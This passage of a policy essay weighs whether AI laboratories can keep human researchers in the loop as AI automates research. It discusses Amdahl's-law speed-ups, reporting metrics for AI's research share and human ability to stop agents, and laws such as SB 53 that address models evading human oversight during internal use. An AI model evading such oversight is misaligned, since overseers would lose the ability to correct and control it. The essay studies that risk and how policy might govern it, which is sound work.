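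Whether a company could do this and stay competitive depends on what else limits its research. If people keep 5% of the work and AI does the rest 100 times as fast, Amdahl's law again gives a speed-up of about 17 times. If the supply of chips allows a speed-up of only 10 times, a competitor gains nothing by removing its researchers. If the chips allow 50 times, that competitor is about three times as fast as the company. Co-improvement therefore slows a company more when labour is the bottleneck than when compute is.

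People may also justify their role in research by making better choices than models do. In the example with plentiful chips, though, human judgment would have to make each round of research about three times as productive to close the gap. A gain that large seems possible when people are choosing between a promising programme and a dead end, but unlikely when they are choosing between two settings of a training run. A company that took co-improvement seriously would assign its people mainly to the first kind of choice.

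This advantage shrinks as models' judgment improves. Once people no longer add much, a company that keeps them in research will have to defend the cost to investors while rivals catch up. Co-improvement could probably survive in the long run only with a rule that bound every leading laboratory, for example one requiring a named person to approve each large training run. But someone could comply with such a rule by approving 50 runs a day without reading the plans, which would contribute nothing to safety.

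Companies could still adopt part of the idea on their own. Tools that help people understand an experiment quickly also help them make decisions faster, so keeping people involved delays the work less. Even a company that cared only about speed would find these tools useful, so competition gives companies a reason to use them as long as people make any of the decisions.

### Reporting what happens inside laboratories

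Almost every rule discussed here depends on figures that only the companies have. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that laboratories report three measurements: the share of AI research and development that AI does, how well people can oversee agents and intervene in what they do, and how the laboratories divide their compute. It published its own figures as an example and said it planned to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such metrics and report incidents.

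Each measurement makes up for a weakness in the others. A high share of work done by AI is less worrying if people can reliably stop an agent, and more worrying if the company is shifting compute from customers to research. Figures on compute are the easiest to audit because they can be checked against purchase records and electricity bills, whereas somebody has to judge whether Claude "led" a task. Chan and colleagues' longer list of 14 metrics would give a fuller picture, but it would take more work to collect and include more information that companies want to keep secret.

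That conflict is already visible in Anthropic's redactions to METR's report. Publishing the missing evidence might have helped other developers go faster, which would defeat the purpose of publishing it. A government could receive the same evidence in confidence, without competitors seeing it. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports this. However, the figures change within months, so the evidence from a single subpoena would soon be out of date.

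Making regular reporting mandatory requires a law, and most existing law concerns products. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. A laboratory can therefore use a model internally for months to improve its successor, possibly with large effects, before most of the Act's obligations begin.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of AI models. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. Every three months, unless they set a different reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of those risks. The law also protects employees who report serious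 dangers.

These duties concern disclosure. The law doesn't set a threshold for AI's share of research or for acceleration, and a company that reports a growing risk from internal use can continue it. Quarterly summaries may also be too infrequent. If a laboratory trains a new model every month, up to three generations could pass between summaries. Amodei's waiting period would restrict internal use directly, but so far it is only an outline for a federal bill and a 14-day experiment at one company.
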